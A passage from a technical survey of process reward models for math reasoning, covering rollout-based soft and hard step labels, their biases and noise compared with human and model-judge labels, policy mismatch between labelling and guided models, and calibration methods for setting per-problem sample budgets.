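A fixed $k$ wastes rollouts on easy cases. If $q$ is 0.99, six successes in six rollouts are enough evidence for most purposes, whereas a prefix with $q$ near 0.5 could use far more rollouts. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six rollouts per prefix and sorts them into three clusters by length and by the probability the model assigned to its own text. It then keeps sampling, up to 32 rollouts, while any cluster's success rate is too uncertain. The label is the average of the cluster success rates, weighted by cluster size, which equals the total number of successes divided by the total number of rollouts. The clusters therefore affect when sampling stops but not how the label is calculated.

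Ma and colleagues produced about 200,000 labelled examples this way and trained a PRM on soft labels, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With this PRM guiding its search, GLM-4-9B scored 76.2% on MATH500, the best result among the PRMs they compared. The paper lists MATH500 as both a source of training problems and a test, so the score is hard to interpret. The other PRMs were also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptive sampling.

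Adaptive stopping can bring bias back into soft labels. A simplified rule samples six rollouts, stops if all six agree, and otherwise continues to 32. A prefix with $q=0.1$ fails six times in a row 53% of the time and gets a label of 0. In the remaining cases the label averages about 0.12, so the overall average is 0.057 instead of 0.1. At $q=0.3$ the average label is 0.27, and above $q=0.5$ the bias is upwards.

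The bias arises because a prefix whose rollouts stopped early counts as much in training as one with all 32 rollouts. Ma and colleagues' loss weights all prefixes equally, although the size of the bias depends on their exact stopping rule. Weighting each prefix's loss by its number of rollouts would remove the bias. In the example with $q=0.1$, the expected number of successes is 1.82 and the expected number of rollouts is 18.2, so their ratio is 0.1, equal to $q$.

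## Mislabelled steps: rollouts, human annotators and model judges

Developers often read a hard label as saying whether the step itself is correct. Under that reading, a wrong step labelled 1 is a *false positive*, and a valid step labelled 0 is a *false negative*.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* illustrates both with scores from a PRM trained on hard labels from eight rollouts. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101:

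1. 10101 = 3 × 3367.
2. 3367 = 7 × 481.
3. 481 is prime, so the prime factors are 3, 7 and 481.
4. The sum is 3 + 481 = 484.

Step 3 is wrong, because 481 = 13 × 37 and the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. But if one rollout from step 3 tests 481 for small factors, finds 13 and finishes with 40, the hard label for step 3 is 1. The PRM gave this step 0.89. (A rollout can also reach the right answer by luck, for instance when a second slip cancels the first.)

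The other problem is a subtraction in base 3, 2121 − 212:

1. 2121 in base 3 is 70.
2. 212 in base 3 is 23.
3. 70 − 23 = 47.
4. 47 in base 3 is 1202.

Every step is correct. If the labelling model makes a mistake converting back to base 3 in all eight rollouts, step 2 still gets the label 0, and steps 3 and 4 are left out of the training data because labelling stops at step 2. The PRM gave step 1 a score of 0.91 and step 2 only 0.40. The paper attributes the low score to failed rollouts, which is doubtful because a model that solves the problem 91% of the time before converting 212 is unlikely to solve it only 40% of the time after converting it correctly. The score looks more like a learning error. Prefix A, the slow but sound enumeration with $q=0.15$, is a clearer candidate for a false negative, since there is a 27% chance that all eight rollouts from it fail.

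### How people labelled PRM800K

Human labellers can judge a step without continuing the solution from it. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues relied on a team at Scale, a data-labelling company, and on many individual labellers. The labellers saw the final answer to each problem but no reference solution, so that they would not be tied to one approach.

The three categories measure slightly more than correctness. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step is all of that and also makes progress. Any other step is negative, including a true statement that makes no sense at that point.

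About 5% of the labels come from a first phase in which labellers compared alternative next steps and could write their own. This was slow, and many solutions got stuck in sensible steps that made no progress. In the second phase, the team sampled complete solutions in ten rounds, ranked them with the current best PRM and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. Each of these solutions contains at least one step that the PRM has misjudged, so its labels are more informative. In a small-scale simulation with a large PRM in place of the human labellers, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. The selection also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers, so only 14% of the solutions end correctly, although 73% of the steps are correct.

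Labelling stopped at the first negative step for two reasons. It kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because process labels then add only the location of the first mistake. It also kept labelling effort down, because finding the first mistake takes no more work than deciding without an answer key whether a solution is correct.

Later datasets treat the remaining steps differently. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label all 1,860 steps of 200 olympiad solutions and count any step derived from a mistake as wrong. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also had experts read whole proofs for *AdvancedMathBench*, because a proof often contains a harmless slip before the error that invalidates it. Their labels separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a notation mistake.

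### How often the experts disagree

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so a labeller could disagree with them on nearly a quarter and still qualify. They later removed labellers whose work declined in quality. An earlier and smaller project, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), discarded about 20% of its labels because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous. Its instructions also mixed two targets by defining a major mistake as either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer.

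The best figures on disagreement come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The problems span four sets, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution or marked the solution correct. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, they had reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed.

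| Problem set | First three agree, flawed solutions | First three agree, correct solutions | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

These rates exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, chiefly because no three of the five annotators agreed. The rates therefore overstate how reliable the annotators are. Even with a reference solution, experts often disagree about where an olympiad solution first goes wrong.

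A model taking the ProcessBench test must name the first wrong step or pass the solution as correct. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and $b$ is the share of correct solutions that it passes, its score is

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that marks every step as correct scores zero. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a threshold. The benchmark therefore tests step correctness, so a PRM that predicted success probability perfectly would lose marks on prefixes like A and B.

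### Language models as judges

A language model can replace the human annotator without needing rollouts or an answer key. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, each problem with a solution in numbered paragraphs. They prompted it to write an analysis of each paragraph in order and to stop at the first error.

It errs mostly by accepting wrong steps. On ProcessBench, it passed 97% of correct GSM8K solutions and 91% of correct Omni-MATH ones, but found the first error in only 63% and 37% of the flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern on solutions from much stronger models, with weak judges accepting nearly every step. Their reported averages for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of valid steps and caught about 14% of wrong ones. GPT-5 did much better, with a harmonic mean of 86% for the two rates.

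Model judges from mid-2026 still make both errors on harder material. Kong and colleagues tested them on 888 university-level proofs, chosen because an automatic verifier gave inconsistent verdicts on them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but also about a fifth of the valid ones. Counting only rejections supported by a sound reason lowered the rejection rate for invalid proofs to 35% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55% for GPT-5.5.

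To counter leniency, Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. This reverses the hard-label rule, which requires only one success in eight. On held-out proofs, the resulting system did much better than GPT-5.5.

### The Lessons study: three label sources compared

Zhang and colleagues compared labels from rollouts, a model judge and humans by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge and the eight-rollout procedure labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The other two training sets were the public Math-Shepherd data, also labelled by rollouts, and PRM800K, labelled by humans. They then tested each PRM on ProcessBench and used it to choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem in seven other benchmarks.

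| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results at finding errors, with the least data. They also worked well on olympiad problems, although PRM800K covers only MATH. Part of their advantage may come from the solutions that were labelled, since GPT-4 wrote them and Lightman and colleagues picked the most deceptive ones. Only the comparison between the judge and the Qwen team's rollouts isolates the effect of the label source. The judge's labels gave better results overall but worse results on GSM8K, where they scored 60.9 and the rollout labels scored 74.0.

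The PRMs make errors similar to those in their labels. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on judge labels passed 95% of correct solutions and located 22% of first errors, while the one trained on the team's rollouts passed 54% and located 12%. False negatives in the rollout labels would produce this result, because rollouts from correct steps often fail on hard problems and the PRM learns to give correct steps low scores.

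Zhang and colleagues then applied *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the rollouts place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. The PRM trained on them scored far higher on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as high as the one trained on all the judge labels. Filtering with the rollouts therefore reduced the training set, but at this scale it added little accuracy over using the judge's labels alone.

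Soft and hard labels performed about equally on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million left after filtering, both on ProcessBench and in best-of-8. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better at classifying steps, but they did not use such a filter. Once the judge has confirmed where the error is, a hard label nearly always matches step correctness, while a soft label of 0.5 on a valid step still reflects how often the labelling model failed later.

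The team also tried stricter cut-offs for counting a step as good, starting at more than one success out of eight. Performance fell as the cut-off rose. This result is compatible with the theoretical analysis in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which finds that positive labels resting on few successes are the least reliable. Those labels can still be correct, and a higher cut-off turns all of them negative, including those on hard but valid steps.

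The team's released models combine hard labels with consensus filtering. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3 and 69.3%. Majority voting solved 66.2%, more than any of the four PRMs in the table.

### How best-of-N can reward tolerance

The PRM trained on the team's rollouts scored highest of the four in best-of-8, but was much worse than the judge-trained and human-trained ones at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N checking only the final answer, since many correct answers come from flawed reasoning. A strict PRM may reject such a solution and choose one with a wrong answer because it missed the mistake, and so score lower than a PRM that tolerates the flawed reasoning.

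The team tested this on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. The PRMs trained on rollouts, judge labels and human labels ranked in the opposite order from their best-of-8 results. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 4% of these solutions, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38%. The team's own filtered models found it in 54% and 58%. Four other public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so they worked partly as outcome reward models.

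The best-of-8 half of this reversal is weakly supported, because only one percentage point separates the three label sources. A PRM can also be both strict and accurate at best-of-8, since the filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM beat all four on both measures. Best-of-8 results don't reliably show whether a PRM can find errors, but they also don't show that finding errors makes selection worse.

### Where rollout labels go wrong

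Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured the errors directly. They sampled eight rollouts from every step of the ProcessBench solutions with each of four models (two Llama and two Qwen, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters), and compared the first step from which all rollouts failed with the first error marked by experts. They also sampled 16 attempts at each problem from scratch. They call the success rate of these attempts self-confidence, and it estimates $q$ for the problem statement alone.

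When the rollouts placed the error too early, the model was usually bad at the problem, so these false negatives clustered at low self-confidence. Errors placed too late clustered at high self-confidence with the stronger Qwen model, because it often repaired the mistake and reached the right answer. With Llama, they were spread more evenly. Most labels that matched the experts' came from problems with high self-confidence, but even there the rollouts often missed the exact step, usually by placing the error slightly too late.

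SCAN, the labelling method built on these findings, drops problems with low self-confidence. On the rest, it accepts solutions with right answers as correct without further rollouts and spends the rollouts on solutions with wrong answers. Steps well before the first failure get a hard label of 1. The two steps just before it, where the rollouts are most likely to have missed a mistake, get a rescaled soft label:

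$$\hat y_t=\min\left(\frac{\hat q_t}{\hat q_0},\,1\right),$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the success rate after step $t$ and $\hat q_0$ is the self-confidence. Take the earlier five-step solution with 7, 6, 6 and 1 successes out of eight, followed by a wrong answer. If $\hat q_0=0.8$, its labels become 1, 1, 0.94, 0.16 and 0, so the collapse at step 4 is now visible.

Dividing by $\hat q_0$ makes labels from weak and strong models more comparable. The label then measures a prefix's chance of success relative to the chance at the start of the problem, rather than the chance itself. Within one problem, prefixes below the cap keep their order, but every prefix that improves on the starting chance gets a 1.

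Ding and colleagues trained a PRM on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, level with the 56.5 from PRM800K. Adding samples from two more models raised the score to 59.1. The paper's headline gain of 39.2 points is measured against the same base model prompted as a judge. In best-of-8 on four benchmarks, the larger dataset gave 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for PRM800K and 68.7% for majority voting. The improvement is concentrated on easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the larger dataset passed only 48% of correct solutions, while the one trained on PRM800K passed 87%. Even with the problems that had the most false negatives dropped, the PRM often failed to recognise sound reasoning on hard problems.

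### Why stronger models and more rollouts don't help

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* claims that rollout labels deviate from human labels regardless of which model produces them or how many rollouts it uses. Hard labels from seven Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, were 61% to 67% accurate when measured against human labels from PRM800K. Size made little difference, with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reaching 66.5% and the 32-billion-parameter general model 63.1%. In PRM800K as a whole, 73% of steps are correct, so if the test subset has a similar balance, labelling every step correct would be more accurate than using any of these models.

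The way hard labels are assigned supports the claim. A step is labelled 1 if any rollout from it succeeds, so more rollouts remove false negatives but add false positives. A stronger model has a similar effect because it fails less often after sound steps and recovers from more of the wrong ones. Results from seven models in one family can't establish how large the disagreement would be with a frontier model, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

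In the first stage of the study's two-stage remedy, a 7-billion-parameter judge checks whether each successful rollout explicitly revises the step under test. If a rollout does, it counts as a failure for that step, so the corrected label reflects the chance of success without revisiting the step. This raised label accuracy for the general 7-billion-parameter model from 61% to 68%. The check can't detect a mistake that the model corrects without saying so or that chance cancels out.

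The second stage deals mainly with false negatives. The developer trains a PRM, replaces any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a threshold, and trains again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 in successive rounds. This method assumes that a large disagreement usually means a bad label. But if the labelling model fails on a whole class of valid steps, the PRM will learn to give those steps low scores. Its scores will then agree with the bad labels, so the labels won't be replaced.

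With 128,000 solutions, the original hard labels produced a PRM that scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. The first stage raised this to 44.3 and the second to 57.4. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 74.7% after the first stage and 75.9% after the second. Majority voting reached 75.8%. A single solution generated without random sampling reached 72.7%, which was higher than the accuracy from choosing among eight with the PRM trained on the original labels.

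### When a "wrong" label is right

In all these studies, a label counts as noise when it disagrees with whether the step is correct. Only some of those labels are also wrong as estimates of the labelling policy's probability of success.

| Step | $q$ | Hard label | Target: correctness | Target: success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but the model usually repairs it | 0.70 | 1 | False positive | About right |
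| Wrong, and one rollout in eight succeeds | 0.05 | 1 | False positive | Far too high |
| Valid, but the model usually fails later | 0.05 | 0 | False negative | About right |
| Valid, and all eight rollouts happen to fail | 0.40 | 0 | False negative | Too low |

The second and fourth rows are errors whichever target is used, so removing them should help any PRM. The second is much more common than the fourth. At $q=0.05$, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 34% of the time, while at $q=0.40$, all eight fail less than 2% of the time. The first and third rows are errors only if the target is correctness.

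Denoising doesn't distinguish between these cases. Prefix B's $q$ of 0.70 comes from rollouts that correct the slip, so if a judge discounts them all, B's label falls to about 0. Consensus filtering tends to remove solutions that contain prefixes like A and B, because the judge and the rollouts disagree about them. A PRM trained on the remaining solutions has few examples in which correctness and success differ, which are the cases where the distinction matters most for search.

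The best-of-8 gains from denoising do not necessarily count against this, because best-of-8 scores finished solutions, in which mistakes can no longer be repaired. The solution that ends in 484 never corrects its slip, yet the PRM trained on the original hard labels gave its steps an average score of 0.82. High scores for repairable steps make that average misleading once a solution is finished, but they could still be useful while it is unfinished. In an appendix on guided search, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and that value models suit search particularly well. For search on problems with checkable answers, it is better to keep the rollout information as soft labels and use a judge, if at all, to catch faults in checking the answers.

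Oversight of reasoning calls for the opposite choice, because a PRM that gives a high score to the false claim that 481 is prime has failed, however often the model recovers from the error. In ProcessBench, about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contain a flawed step, and a PRM that predicted success perfectly would give those finished solutions the highest score. Gan and colleagues also found that direct step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors. In their experiments, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly on ProcessBench. Rollouts also need an answer to check against. Most of the problems in *Hard2Verify* are open-ended, so a developer who wants step labels for them has to use human experts or a model judge, both of which make errors.

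## Labels from one model used to guide another

A PRM whose only input is the text of a prefix gives that prefix the same score whichever model will continue from it, and that score can't be right for every model.

Models differ widely in their chance of success even before the first step. In experiments by Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved MATH500 problems in 80% of single attempts and Llama-3.2-1B in 23%. These figures are each model's average $q$ for the problem statements alone. If two models succeed from a prefix with probabilities $q_a$ and $q_b$, a shared score is wrong by at least $|q_a-q_b|/2$ for one of them. On these problems, the average error is therefore at least about 29 percentage points for one of the two models. A PRM could learn to use differences in style to infer which model wrote a later prefix, but a problem statement contains no such evidence.

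*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training on rollout labels as fitting the value function of the reference rollout policy, and *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) likewise computes its step rewards under the initial policy. If a developer uses such a PRM to guide a different model, the PRM at best accurately predicts how the labelling policy would perform.

### When the mismatch changes the ranking

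Suppose a search has to choose between two prefixes, one that commits the solution to a short route with a hard step and one that commits it to a long route of easy steps.

| Prefix | $q$, labelling policy | $q$, guided policy |
|---|---|---|
| Short, hard route | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Long, easy route | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A PRM that predicted the labelling policy's success perfectly would score the short route higher, and the guided model would then succeed 20% of the time instead of 60%. This reversal can occur with ordinary models that perform almost equally on easy steps but very differently on the hard one. If the long route has eight equally difficult steps, the labelling policy gets each one right about 97% of the time and the guided policy about 94%.

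Now suppose the PRM scores the short route 0.5 and the long route 0.9, both 0.3 above the guided model's true success rates. The search still picks the long route, so the error affects only budgets and stopping rules. For a 95% chance of at least one correct completion, the guided model needs four samples from the long route. A score of 0.9 implies that two are enough, but two give only an 84% chance.

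A perfect PRM for the labelling policy ranks two prefixes in the wrong order for the guided policy when the labelling policy's advantage, $q_1-q_2$, is larger for the worse prefix by more than the difference between their values of $q_2$. In the table, the advantage is 0.7 for the short route and 0.2 for the long one. This difference of 0.5 exceeds the 0.4 that separates the routes under the guided policy, so the PRM scores the worse route higher. Rescaling can't repair this, because any increasing function of the scores leaves 0.9 above 0.8. A correction has to use the content of the prefix and some evidence about how the guided model handles it.

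In *PRM-BAS*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on rollout success rates to guide models that read images as well as text. They report that their method generalises well across models of different sizes and architectures, which suggests that a PRM can be useful for models other than the one that labelled its data.

### Search changes the policy too

Even labels from the guided model assume that it will finish the solution by plain sampling, whereas a beam search will go on pruning.

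In another invented example, a model continues from two prefixes. From the first, it chooses a workable method 20% of the time and then finishes correctly 95% of the time, so $q=0.19$. From the second, it always uses the same method and makes an arithmetic slip near the end 70% of the time, so $q=0.30$. If the search samples four next steps from whichever prefix it keeps, and the PRM can detect the workable method but not the slip, the chance of success from the first prefix rises to 56%. The chance from the second stays at 30%, so ranking by $q$ picks the wrong prefix.

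The ideal target is the chance that the rest of the search succeeds, which depends on the beam width and on the PRM itself. A developer could produce labels by running the whole search from each prefix, but that would take many times more compute than ordinary rollouts, and the labels would be out of date whenever the PRM changed. This problem does not arise if the only remaining step is to sample complete solutions and recognise a correct one, because the chance of success then always rises with $q$.

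### Six guided models under one PRM

Park and colleagues measured how far a PRM's scores were from the success rates of six guided models. The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The guided models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two models DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen on long reasoning from its R1 model (R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B). For each problem, each guided model wrote eight solutions and then eight rollouts from every prefix of each solution.

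The experimenters then calibrated the PRM separately for each guided model, using rollouts on 500 problems from the MATH training set. They replaced its output layer with one that predicts three quantiles of the success rate (10%, 50% and 90%) and fine-tuned a small number of other parameters. For a quantile level $\beta$, the loss on a prediction $r$ when the observed success rate is $\hat q$ is

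$$\ell_\beta(r,\hat q)=\beta\max(0,\hat q-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,r-\hat q).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, an overestimate adds nine times as much loss as an underestimate of the same size. Raising $r$ slightly increases the loss at a rate of $1-\beta$ for every case below $r$ and reduces it at a rate of $\beta$ for every case above it. These effects balance when a fraction $\beta$ of the cases lie below $r$, so training moves the prediction to the $\beta$-quantile.

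The table gives Brier scores before and after calibration, with the median as the calibrated prediction. Here the score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the rollout success rate, rather than a single 0 or 1 outcome, so an accurate PRM can score close to zero.

| Guided model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
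| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, calibration lowers the Brier score from 0.414 to 0.069, which reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.64 to 0.26. Before calibration, overestimates accounted for 97% of the Brier score. The striking score of 0.003 for Llama-3.2-1B is the least impressive result, because that model solves an AIME problem in 0.4% of its attempts and a predictor that always output zero would do about as well.

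Policy mismatch does not explain all of these errors, because the Qwen team's filtered hard labels would lead a PRM to overestimate $q$ even for the model that produced the labels. Comparing guided models is more informative, since the PRM and the MATH500 problems stay the same. The uncalibrated Brier score ranges from 0.101 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.241 for Llama-3.2-1B, and most of that range must come from differences between the models and the solutions they write.

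Park and colleagues also tried three standard corrections that use only the score: temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme; isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve; and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average success rate of similar scores. These helped with weak models on MATH500, where nearly all the scores were too high, but generally failed on AIME. Quantile regression can also use the content of the prefix, such as the type of problem and how far the solution has got, so it could correct a reversed ranking. In best-of-N, however, they still ranked solutions with the original PRM.

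Labelling eight solutions to each of 500 problems, with 20 steps per solution and eight rollouts per step, takes 640,000 rollouts, and each new guided model needs its own set.

### Turning a success probability into a sample budget

Park and colleagues wanted calibrated scores mainly for *instance-adaptive scaling*, which sets the number of samples separately for each problem. They use the earlier formula, $N=\log(1-C)/\log(1-p)$, rounded up. The chance that all $N$ independent samples fail, $(1-p)^N$, must be at most $1-C$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest $N$ that meets this requirement.

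The rule needs a cautious estimate of $p$. Suppose a PRM gives similar scores to a group of problems, half with $p=0.1$ and half with $p=0.7$. Using the average of 0.4, the rule gives six samples for a target of $C=0.95$, but six samples solve a problem from the harder half only 47% of the time. Using the 10% quantile, which is 0.1, gives 29 samples and reaches the target for both halves, but oversamples the easier one. The experiments used this quantile with $C=0.99$ and a cap of 64 samples.

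Label noise makes the estimate even more conservative. If a prefix has a $q$ of exactly 0.5, the success rate measured from eight rollouts has a 10% quantile of 0.25. A PRM that learned this quantile perfectly would result in 17 samples when seven are enough.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500 when the original PRM picks the best solution and either the original or the calibrated PRM sets the budget.

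| Guided model | One sample | All 64 samples | Budget from original PRM | Budget from calibrated PRM | Share of 64 samples used after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 34% |
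| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

With the original PRM, the average budget was 1.04 samples for every guided model, so best-of-N rarely had more than one answer to choose from. This lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 25 percentage points. A problem gets a budget of one only if the PRM scores its statement at 0.99 or higher, so nearly every statement must have received such a score. A likely reason is that the PRM was trained to flag the first wrong step, and a problem statement contains no steps.

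Calibration recovered most of the accuracy and shifted samples toward harder problems. Problems at the easiest of MATH's five levels received about a quarter as many samples as those at the hardest. The calibrated budgets could save little on AIME, where they used 91% to 100% of the samples. The AIME test has only 60 problems, so accuracy there is too noisy to interpret. R1-Qwen-7B dropped from 26.7% to 18.0% with 96% of the samples, while Qwen2.5-7B rose from 11.7% to 18.9% with 91%.

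Park and colleagues prove that the rule reaches a success rate of at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, where $\tilde\beta$ is no smaller than the chosen quantile level. With their settings, this lower bound is at most 89%. The proof assumes no cap on samples, a selector that always recognises a correct answer, and test problems drawn from the same distribution as the calibration problems. The last assumption excludes AIME, and the first two explain why Llama-3.2-1B could finish at 46%.

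In beam search, the same rule can set either how many next steps to sample from each prefix or how many prefixes to keep. The rule treats every continuation as an independent attempt at the whole solution, although the search will prune most of them. Even so, with R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, adapting the number of next steps gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the fixed beam, and used 37% as many generations. These were single runs in which the search pruned only after every fifth step.

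### Three PRMs crossed with six guided models

Park and colleagues repeated the best-of-64 test with two other PRMs: the one from *Math-Shepherd*, and ReasonEval-7B, which assesses steps for redundancy as well as validity. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| Guided model | One sample | Qwen PRM | Math-Shepherd PRM | ReasonEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 29.0% |
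| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 56.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 77.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 75.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 76.4% | 53.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 62.8% |

A PRM can be well calibrated on average and still rank solutions poorly. ReasonEval's scores were fairly well calibrated from the start, but it improved three of the guided models and made the other three worse. R1-Llama-8B scored 14 points lower when ReasonEval was used to pick one of 64 solutions than when one was picked at random. The Qwen PRM was poorly calibrated at first but selected well.

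This is weak evidence about policy mismatch, however. A finished solution is already correct or incorrect, so its $q$ is the same under every policy, either 0 or 1, and $q_1-q_2$ is zero. ReasonEval's failures with the R1 models more likely reflect how it handles their long solutions. Mismatch has its full effect only on partial solutions, where there is little crossed evidence. The beam-search tests for the Math-Shepherd PRM and ReasonEval used 100 MATH problems and 30 AIME problems, with one run each. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing best-of-N scorers with several policies and budgets, and testing a scorer meant for search inside the search algorithm that will use it, but few PRMs have had both tests.

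### Calibration by optimal transport

Quantile regression requires the developer to choose the quantile levels before training, and because the network predicts each quantile separately, its 90% quantile can be lower than its 80% quantile. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) learn the whole quantile function instead.

Their method comes from optimal transport, the theory of turning one probability distribution into another while minimizing a measure of the distance moved. When the distributions are over single numbers and the measure is squared distance, the best map never changes the order of the values, so it can serve as a quantile function, whose values never fall as the level rises. To guarantee this, the method uses the slope of a neural network built to be convex, since the slope of a convex function never decreases. A second network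 helps with training. Both networks take a compressed version of the PRM's internal state as input, so each prefix gets its own quantile function. The method preserves the order of levels within each prefix, but it can still change how different prefixes are ranked.

With a full distribution, the budget rule can average the chance of success over all plausible values of $p$ instead of relying on one quantile. In the earlier example, where $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, this rule finds the smallest $N$ for which

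$$\tfrac12\big[1-0.9^N\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-0.3^N\big]\ge 0.95 .$$

The answer is 22, between the six samples from the average and the 29 from the lower quantile.

With the Qwen PRM, the method lowered the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for a quantile-regression baseline. (The MATH500 figures include problems used for training.) With the Math-Shepherd PRM, the Brier score on AIME rose by an average of 52%, and for R1-Qwen-7B it rose from 0.17 to 0.47. Quantile regression did even worse on average. Ma and colleagues note that their method can't correct a PRM with unreliable signals and is sensitive to a change in the type of problem. Calibration learned on MATH can therefore worsen AIME scores that were reasonable before.

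These results don't show that optimal transport beats the original quantile-regression method. The baseline trains one linear layer on fixed internal states, whereas Park and colleagues also fine-tuned parts of the network. Even before calibration, the two papers report different Brier scores for the same PRM, guided model and AIME problems. Ma and colleagues report 0.716, compared with 0.414 in Park and colleagues' paper. After calibration, Ma and colleagues report 0.295 with optimal transport, while Park and colleagues report 0.069 with their original method.

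When the calibrated distribution set the sampling budget in best-of-N, accuracy rose steadily with the budget. The uncalibrated PRM kept the budget in a narrow range, and accuracy stayed flat. Much of the gain over the uncalibrated PRM therefore comes from drawing more samples.

### An ensemble weighted towards low scores

The two calibration methods need rollouts from the guided model. BayesianPRM, by Qiao and colleagues, tries to do without them.

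The experimenters first looked separately for errors from unfamiliar problems and errors from policy mismatch, using a PRM built on InternVL3-8B, which reads images and text. When the test labels came from the same source as the training labels, errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. They then measured success rates with a weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B. The PRM overestimated these rates on average, even on a familiar type of problem, as a policy mismatch should cause it to. The overestimate was larger on MathVision, but those problems were also unfamiliar, so that test doesn't separate the two sources of error.

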